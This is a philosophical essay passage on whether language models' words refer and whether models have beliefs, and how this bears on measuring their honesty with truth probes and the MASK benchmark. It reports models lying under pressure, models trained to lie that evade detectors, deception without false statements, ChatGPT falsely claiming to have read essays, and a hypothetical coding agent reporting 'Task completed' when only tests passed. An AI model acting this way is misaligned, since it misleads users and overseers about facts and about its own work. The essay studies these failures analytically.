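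In their second example, even the thing named is new. Suppose a model draws a boat out of keyboard symbols and writes, "Call the crooked slash at the top Tilby." A user asks what would happen if Tilby fell off, and the model replies that the boat would lose its mast. The model can't have copied this use of "Tilby", because neither the drawing nor the slash's name existed before.

Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that might supply the referent:

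- **The raters' intentions.** Models without feedback tuning could probably do the task too.
- **The makers' intentions.** A thermometer can display a temperature that no one has ever thought about because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if "Tilby" referred only in the first.
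- **The user's intentions.** The request could come from a program that strings words together at random, and the name would still seem to refer.
- **The reader's intentions.** They think this is the most promising option, but a reader could understand marks made by the wind equally well.

A simpler explanation is that the model *intends* "Tilby" to stand for the slash. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Attributing this intention to the model lets us predict how it will answer further questions about Tilby.

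How much this should change someone's mind depends on how likely they think interpretationism is. Suppose Maria gives it a probability of 0.3. If it is true, she thinks the chance that models have intentions is 0.4 before she sees the boat and 0.8 afterwards. If it is false, she thinks the chance is 0.1 either way. Her overall probability rises from 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19 to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. So the case gives her evidence that models have intentions, but she can still think they probably don't.

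The new name's reference can also be explained without intentions. Leverrier could have named Neptune by describing it, and "the crooked slash at the top" describes the slash. If the words in that description have derivative reference, and "Call … Tilby" keeps the function it has in people's writing, the new name gets its referent from old words. Similarly, when an online shop's software labels a purchase "order K7731", the new label refers to that purchase even though no one has it in mind and the software has no intentions.

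So a new name is not in itself good evidence of attitudes. The shop's software can't discuss what would happen if the order went missing, or tell a story about it. If the boat example shows that the model has intentions, it does so because the model can go on to say many sensible things about Tilby.

### Designers, raters and writers on different planets

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the makers' intentions, arguing that ChatGPT's words refer because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. The paper's author and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although no employee was thinking of either. The general purposes of the bank and its customers are enough for it to refer. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the right temperature displays a truth because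 its makers designed it to.

The essay denies that ChatGPT inherits referents through Kripke's causal chains, because training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. Part of its support is ChatGPT's own description of how it works. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT's output also stated that such descriptions come from published documents and not from looking inside itself.

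Usually it makes no difference whether the writers, the raters or the designers determine what a model's words refer to, because they all live on Earth. But suppose the writers live on Earth, the raters on Twin Earth and the designers on a planet with some third liquid. Each group calls its own planet's liquid "water" and doesn't know about the other planets.

| What gives "water" its referent | Referent |
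|---|---|
| The writers whose word the model copied | H₂O |
| The raters' standard of accuracy | XYZ |
| The designers' aim of giving true answers | The third liquid |

Before any tuning, "water" most plausibly refers to H₂O, because the model repeats what people on Earth wrote about their liquid, even if its designers wanted it to tell them about their own. It would be strange if "water" came to refer to XYZ after raters marked answers only for politeness. But XYZ would become a better candidate if the raters spent years correcting what the model said about the liquid, as it did for the model with a camera that engineers moved to Twin Earth and kept training there.

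### Two identical models, one of which refers

Søgaard objects to the view that only chatbots' words refer. Suppose model A already answers so well that tuning it into a chatbot, model B, changes none of its weights. A and B are identical, but on this view only B's words refer. If people then upload both models and make copies of the copies, there will soon be thousands of identical files. Søgaard finds it absurd that only some of them would contain a model whose words refer.

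Tuning could leave a model's weights unchanged, though this would be unusual. Some methods change the weights in proportion to how far an answer's score is above or below the average for that question. If every answer scores ten out of ten, none differs from the average, so the weights don't change.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept similar results. They say that if a model's random starting weights happened to match those of a fully trained model, its states would not be about anything. If ordinary training on text happened to produce the weights of a tuned model, the resulting model's states would be about only what ordinary training could make them about.

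An externalist should not be surprised that identical things can differ in this way. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, however many copies of it there are. Selection can also give a thing a function without changing it. If a locksmith tries an old key in a new lock and it fits, he doesn't need to file it. The key now has the job of opening that door, while an identical key in a drawer does not. Similarly, B's states were tested and left unchanged, but they would have been changed if B's answers had been bad.

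But Søgaard's case is harder to accept than Twin Earth. The twins' words refer to different liquids, so the same guess about what water is made of can be true when one model makes it and false when the other does. A and B would produce the same sentence about the same liquid, yet it would be true when B produces it and neither true nor false when A does, although A learned it from the same texts. It is hard to see why anyone should care which of these files they have, whereas a shopkeeper has a reason to care whether a banknote is forged.

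This counts against making *all* reference depend on feedback, not against externalism. If A's words refer because A copied them from people, they refer before tuning, and B's refer to the same things. Tuning may still give some of B's inner states a function that A's lack, but that is much less surprising. The objection also has less force against Coelho Mollo and Millière than Søgaard suggests, since they allow that training on text can sometimes be enough.

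Søgaard gives another example. One company tunes a copy of a model to avoid sexism, another tunes a second copy to be socialist, and the two copies end up identical. He asks whether the copies' outputs would mean different things. They needn't, because both companies started with the same English words and neither tried to change what those words refer to.

### Do readers supply the meaning?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these accounts. They argue that a model's outputs only *seem* meaningful, although people can use them to form true beliefs and even gain knowledge. In one of their examples, Sita says, "There is something in the boot." In Canada a boot is footwear, but in Britain it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. They argue that Sita's intention determines which kind of English she is speaking. If a model without intentions produces the sentence, nothing determines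 which kind of English it is, and a reader can only supply a meaning.

Yet they accept that Sita can pass on a meaning without knowing it. If she overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window," the first speaker's intention determines which kind of bat her report is about. They attribute this to deference. But a photocopy of a note about the bat would also keep the note's meaning, and a photocopier doesn't defer to anyone. So the intention that gives a word its meaning doesn't have to belong to whatever produces the word on a particular occasion.

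The two views also differ over mistakes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where a British car keeps its spare wheel, and it answers, "In the boot." A reader who takes "boot" to mean footwear seems to have misunderstood the answer. If readers supply all the meaning, that reader has only chosen a less useful interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the reader has misapplied the conventions of British English. But this is a mistake about the answer only if the answer is in British English and doesn't merely look like it, as marks in dust might. The way the model produced the answer supports the view that it is in British English, because the model would not have written "boot" if British drivers had not used the word for that part of a car.

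## What follows for belief and honesty

Even if the chatbot's answer about the spare wheel, "In the boot", is in British English, the chatbot may not *believe* that the wheel is in the boot. People often talk as if models had beliefs, and they accuse models of lying, which seems to require beliefs. But in a report such as "The model believes that water boils at 100 degrees", the word "water" specifies what the belief is about. If it is unclear what the model's word "water" refers to, it is also unclear which belief the report attributes to the model.

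### Which liquid does the model have beliefs about?

Putnam's argument was about words, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Colin McGinn and Burge soon extended it to beliefs. On this view, the doubles of 1750 also had beliefs about different liquids. If twin models have beliefs, those beliefs seem to be about different liquids too.

How we can describe these beliefs depends on the theory we accept. If only narrow roles count, we can report what the twins share, such as a state that leads both to write "It's boiling" when a user mentions water at 100 degrees. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests describing such beliefs with a phrase like "the clear liquid around here", which usually explains behaviour about as well as "water" does. For a text-only model, "here" would have to mean the place where the writers lived.

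On wide-role and causal theories, the Earth model has beliefs about H₂O and its twin has beliefs about XYZ. An interpreter then needs to know both how a model works inside and where its words came from. Chalmers accepts this as one way to deal with externalism, but warns that the relevant facts about the environment may be unknown.

Interpretationism, which attributes whatever beliefs best explain a system's behaviour, gives a less definite answer. If an engineer on Earth receives the Twin Earth model by mistake, attributing beliefs about H₂O to it will predict every sentence it writes. An interpretationist who thinks this attribution is wrong has to count the model's history as part of what needs explaining. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that describing early models as having beliefs wasn't always useful, but that highly capable models are coherent enough for such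 descriptions to predict their behaviour well. The paper also grants that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that models believe anything.

Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually build a *thought log*, a running list of a model's beliefs, goals and other *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes to something that can be true or false. The log has to record the attitude as well as the topic. If it showed only that a model's states involve earthquakes, we couldn't tell whether the model believes one has happened or wants one to happen. An entry for either of two twin models might read, "Judges, with 80% confidence, that water is made of two elements." The two models' logs would match word for word, although their entries would be about different liquids.

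To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers suggests speaking of *generalised* attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. It may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. This makes it easier to say that a model has something like beliefs, but not to say what they are about. Two identical thermostats in neighbouring rooms can be in the same state, even though each one's state concerns the temperature of its own room.

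### Starting from what people observe

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that we don't need a theory of reference to know that ChatGPT can talk about Paris, just as we don't need one to know that people can. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers correctly when someone asks it what the capital of France is. They then argue that whatever answers a question normally understands it and knows the answer, that whatever knows something has beliefs, and so on, until they conclude that the model has a mind much like ours.

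They treat a system's answers as evidence that it has beliefs, without claiming that having beliefs *consists* in answering questions. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence of Jones's guilt, and the bare possibility that Jones is innocent is no reason to doubt it. Similarly, they say, thought experiments about systems that behave as we do but lack minds show at most that the evidence could mislead us.

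The argument relies on people being excellent at recognising minds. Cappelen and Dever point out that people don't think trees are talking to them, but trees don't produce sentences. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn what users typed into follow-up questions. Stone and Stojnić (2026) recall in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that users who played along felt as though they were talking with a sympathetic person. This suggests that people are less reliable at recognising minds when engineers have built something to write as people do. It doesn't show that today's models lack beliefs, since they are vastly more capable than ELIZA.

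Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't explain why a belief is about one city rather than another. People on two identical planets can each watch a model answer a question about Paris, and each will naturally assume it means their own Paris. Cappelen and Dever still want philosophers to work out the right version of externalism, and they treat the model's ability to talk about Paris as a fact for that theory to explain. Until then, an observer who reports what a model believes about Paris uses their own word "Paris" to pick out the city, and the report is correct only if the model's word refers to the same city.

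### Reading "true" and "false" from a model's vectors

Researchers also look for beliefs inside models. Just as a probe can convert the vector for a place name into a latitude, a *truth probe* uses the vector for a sentence to estimate whether the model treats the sentence as true. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) describes one kind, which uses the difference between the average vectors for true and false sentences. Suppose vectors have only two numbers and average (4, 1) for true sentences and (2, 1) for false ones. The averages differ only in the first number, so the probe can ignore the second. If it subtracts 2 from the first number and divides by 2, true sentences score 1 on average and false ones score 0. A new sentence with the vector (3.5, 6) scores 0.75. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and researchers often use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to decide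 how much weight each should get.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used such probes to test whether a model that plays Darwin comes to believe what Darwin believed. They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. For each of 15 characters, they then applied it to 120 false statements that people of the character's time accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". As in the small example, 0 was the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

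After the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character, it played its parts convincingly, but the outdated beliefs scored only 0.05 higher, at 0.43. When they started the model's reply with one of these beliefs and then asked whether it was sure, it defended the belief 14% of the time. In a deeper method, they trained the model on a written account of the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. The model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time and relied on them in 70% of later questions, yet their scores rose by only 0.12. The largest rise, 0.28, came from training that makes models behave badly in general, and was mainly in statements that denied or praised historical atrocities.

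With the deeper method, the model defends claims and reasons from them, so an interpretationist might say that it believes them, but the probe suggests that it mostly doesn't. Neither result is decisive. The prompt still specified which character to play, and a model that was only better at acting would also defend the character's opinions. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and not whether the model believes it.

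Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods, found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, and argued that such methods are unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons. One of the two, by Burns and colleagues, relies on the logical relation between a statement and its negation (*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, 2026), so it doesn't need anyone to label sentences as true or false. If the method gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1.

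But a signal for what an encyclopedia would say, or for what most people think, could produce the same pair of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) accepts that this kind of coherence isn't enough. It also requires that the signal be accurate, that it work the same way across different subjects and that the model use it.

Newer probes generalise better. *Social Priors* (2026) reports fitting one probe to the model Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations together with their negations, and then applying it unchanged to 15 versions of the model further trained on different accounts of the world. Given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe scored the true one higher at least 94% of the time in every version. But with a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, it typically caught only half of the true ones.

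*Did You Lie?* reports less encouraging results. It trained 13 models to lie and checked that the models' written reasoning showed the opposite belief. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt asked for a lie. But every detector that relied on the model's vectors or output probabilities did much worse when training had made the model lie.

### The same reading on both planets

Twin models compute the same vector for "Water is made of two elements", which is true on Earth but false on Twin Earth if XYZ is made of three. A probe therefore gives the sentence the same score in both models, say 0.9, although the score would indicate a true belief in one and a false belief in the other. Neither the vector nor the probe's formula explains this difference.

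The people who build the probe supply the labels "true" and "false." As Chalmers notes, training a probe requires knowing which statements are true. If researchers on both planets included the sentence about two elements in their training statements, one group would label it true and the other false. The two groups could therefore end up with slightly different probes for the same model.

Cappelen and Dever make a related point about networks that recognise animals. Researchers might find the image that most strongly activates one part of a network and decide that it shows a dog's snout. The image itself is only a pattern of pixels that the researchers call a snout. The network detects snouts only if something about the network makes the image an image of a snout. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that matching a model's inner states to facts doesn't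 show that the model represents those facts, since models with similar inner structures can be sensitive to different properties.

Researchers can learn more by changing a vector and watching what the model does, as they did with Othello-GPT's record of the board. If they altered the signal for the sentence about water, both twins might start to write that water is a single element. This would show that the models use the signal, but not which liquid it concerns. In practice, an engineer who knows where a model's training texts came from can usually identify what the word refers to, so the probe is still useful.

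### Why honesty can survive a change of referent

A statement is *honest* if it matches what the speaker believes and *accurate* if it matches the facts. Suppose again that XYZ is made of three elements, and that each twin believes and writes the sentence "Water is made of two elements".

| | Earth model | Twin Earth model |
|---|---|---|
| What it believes | H₂O is made of two elements | XYZ is made of two elements |
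| What it says | H₂O is made of two elements | XYZ is made of two elements |
| Honest? | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate? | Yes | No |

Someone who doesn't know which liquid a model's word refers to can't tell whether the sentence is accurate, but can still tell that it is honest. If the twins had written "Water is a single element" to please a user, both would have contradicted their beliefs.

Let *m* be the mapping from a model's sentences to the conditions that would make them true. Let *b* be the sentence that expresses its belief and *s* the sentence it writes. What the model says agrees with what it believes if *m*(*s*) = *m*(*b*). When *s* and *b* are the same sentence, this holds for every *m*. When *s* is the negation of *b*, they conflict on every mapping that treats "not" in the normal way. Whether the facts fit *m*(*b*), however, can depend on *m*. It doesn't change with every change of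 mapping, since the reshuffling of referents in the permutation argument leaves every sentence's truth value the same.

People are in much the same position. In an argument reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian imagines people who move slowly from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. They can't tell whether their thoughts are about water or its twin, so externalism seems to prevent them from knowing their own minds. Burge replies that a thought about one's own thought gets its content from that first thought. When someone says "I believe that water is wet", the word "water" stands for whichever liquid the belief is about. If Burge is right, people can sincerely report their beliefs without knowing what makes those beliefs about one liquid rather than another.

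The formula needs one correction, because honesty depends partly on the roles words play in a speaker's thinking, which twin models share, and not just on what the words refer to. Anna, who doesn't know that groundhogs are woodchucks, believes that the animal in her garden is a groundhog. If she tells a neighbour "It's a woodchuck" to mislead him, she is being dishonest, even though the same facts would make her statement and her belief true, because the two words play different roles in her thinking.

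### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns the distinction into a test with 1,500 examples. Each example has a factual claim, neutral questions about it and a prompt that pressures the model to say something false.

One claim in the MASK test concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. If a model gives that figure in response to every neutral question about the rate, the figure counts as the model's belief. If the model then writes "7%" in a press statement for a politician who wants a low number, that counts as a lie. A model that gives 9% in both cases is honest but inaccurate. (MASK measures accuracy by comparing the model's *belief* with the facts, but for an honest model, comparing its statement with the facts would give the same result.) If the neutral answers vary, the model counts as having no belief on the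 matter. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

On MASK, ten well-known models of the time lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty may be partly due to how MASK counts lies. A model without a stable belief can't lie by this standard, and larger models had stable beliefs more often. MASK also has a normalised score, which leaves out cases where the model has no stable belief.

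Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86% of them. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o, in effect, whether it had lied. In clear cases, its answers matched the test's verdict 84% of the time. That 84% agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because asking a model whether its last answer was true is close to asking the neutral question again.

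A harder problem is that MASK doesn't test whether the model intends to deceive anyone. Its designers tried to choose situations where the output could plausibly mislead someone. But *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes some MASK prompts as requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to produce disinformation. It is less clear that a model is *asserting* anything when it writes words for someone else to use.

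Some evidence suggests that models can recognise this difference. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Both halves could be true, but asserting them together would be absurd, because asserting something implies believing it. The models generally rated such sentences as more sensible than contradictions but less sensible than ordinary sentences. When the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the share of "yes, that makes sense" answers rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first, and by 40 for those that didn't. However, the models' written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about this well-known paradox rather than working out what the speaker believed.

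Later results show that low MASK scores aren't inevitable. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), most of the models tested were honest about 45% of the time, but gpt-oss-120b scored 88%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 54% to 81% by adjusting the model's vectors as it wrote. This didn't require knowing what makes the model's words refer to anything, and the adjustment would have the same effect on the model's twin.

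It is less clear how far the scores predict behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models and found no significant link between their honesty scores and how often they won a game as an impostor, though a sample of 12 could easily miss one. MASK also counts only false statements, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. For example, a car seller can deceive a buyer who asks about past accidents by answering "It passed its inspection last month". Truth probes detect falsehood, so they can miss such deception.

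### When "task completed" means "the tests passed"

The argument that honesty survives a change of referent assumes that a model's statements and beliefs share one mapping from words to the world, but they might not. Suppose someone on Twin Earth asks a model trained on Earth whether the water in their kettle is safe to drink, and it replies "Yes, it is." As in the earlier kettle example, the reply is about XYZ, but the belief behind it is about H₂O. If the reply is false, the model has made a mistake but hasn't lied, because it has no belief that XYZ is unsafe.

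Suppose developers train a coding agent by rewarding it for writing "Task completed" whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. Across 1,000 tasks, 950 programs pass the tests, and 940 of those work. No program that fails the tests works. An agent that wrote the phrase exactly when the tests passed would get 950 rewards, while one that wrote it exactly when the program worked would get only 940. Training could therefore produce an inner state that tracks whether the tests passed and triggers the phrase. The phrase might still have its ordinary English meaning, because the agent learned it from people.

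Cappelen and Dever describe a similar possibility. An AI system that rates borrowers might output "Lucie is high risk" but mean something different by those words than we do.

Now suppose the agent builds a login page that passes the tests but doesn't let anyone log in, and then writes "Task completed". There are at least four ways to describe this:

| What the agent believes | What it says | Verdict |
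|---|---|---|
| The page doesn't work | The page works | It is lying |
| The page works | The page works | It is honest but wrong |
| The tests passed | The tests passed | It is honest and right, but means something unusual by "completed" |
| The tests passed | The page works | It says something false without believing or disbelieving it |

The last description is the exception to the argument about honesty. Changing what the inner state is about changes the agent's belief but not its statement, so the two no longer agree. The agent isn't being honest, because it doesn't believe what it says, but it isn't lying either, because it doesn't believe that the page is broken.

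Experiments can help show what the agent means by "completed", whereas no experiment on twin models could reveal which liquid each has beliefs about. Researchers can find or create cases in which the tests pass but the page doesn't work, then ask the agent, without using the word "completed", whether a user could now log in. If it answers no but still reports that the task is complete, it is either lying or using "completed" in an unusual way. What it infers from the word can help researchers decide between these explanations. If it then tells the user to launch the site, it is treating "completed" as people usually do.

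The agent's response to correction should also provide evidence. If someone tells it that nobody can log in, an agent that made an honest mistake should take back "Task completed", much as Burge's patient gave up the belief about his thigh, but an agent that means only that the tests passed has no reason to do so. Finally, researchers could alter only the state that tracks the tests and see whether the agent still writes the phrase. None of these results would be conclusive alone. For example, the agent might withdraw the phrase only because training rewarded apologies. But if the results from many tasks agreed, they would strongly support one description over the others.

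A test like MASK could miss the problem. If the neutral question is "Is the task completed?", the same inner state may lead the agent to answer "Yes", and the test will count the agent as honest. A question in different words, such as the one about logging in, is more likely to expose the problem. MASK includes indirect questions about some of its claims, but only to check that a belief is consistent. It also uses facts that its designers could look up, whereas in real work the agent may be the only one who has tried the page.

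### Can a model without beliefs be dishonest?

Some people will reject all four descriptions because they think a chatbot is neither honest nor dishonest. Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs can't lie by their definition, which is why they count a consistent pattern of answers as a belief. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's outputs are meaningless, there is no statement to compare with a belief. And if models can't be committed to claims, as Sambrotta argues, they can't make assertions.

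Even so, a sceptic can measure much of what users care about, including how often people form true beliefs when they read a chatbot's outputs as ordinary English, and how often those outputs change when someone would prefer a different answer. Such changes would make the chatbot unreliable in a specific and worrying way, even if it isn't lying. The sceptic can read MASK's figure of 63% for Grok 2 without assuming that the model lied, as the share of examples in which its answer under pressure contradicted its answers to neutral questions.

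Accuracy doesn't require beliefs either, as long as the outputs mean something. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences can have their ordinary meanings, and be true or false, even if the chatbot has no intentions or other mental states. They discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays. It replied that it was reading "every word", although it hadn't retrieved the texts, and it quoted lines she had never written. Its claim about reading the essays was false whether or not it believed anything. Stone and Stojnić add that we can fault a chatbot for inventing quotations only if its words could have referred to real ones.

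The sceptic's measurements can also distinguish problems that need different remedies. If a model gives the wrong poverty rate even when asked neutrally, it needs better information. If it gives the right figure until a politician wants a lower one, more information won't help, and its developers need to change what training rewards. The coding agent's developers first need tests that fail when nobody can log in.
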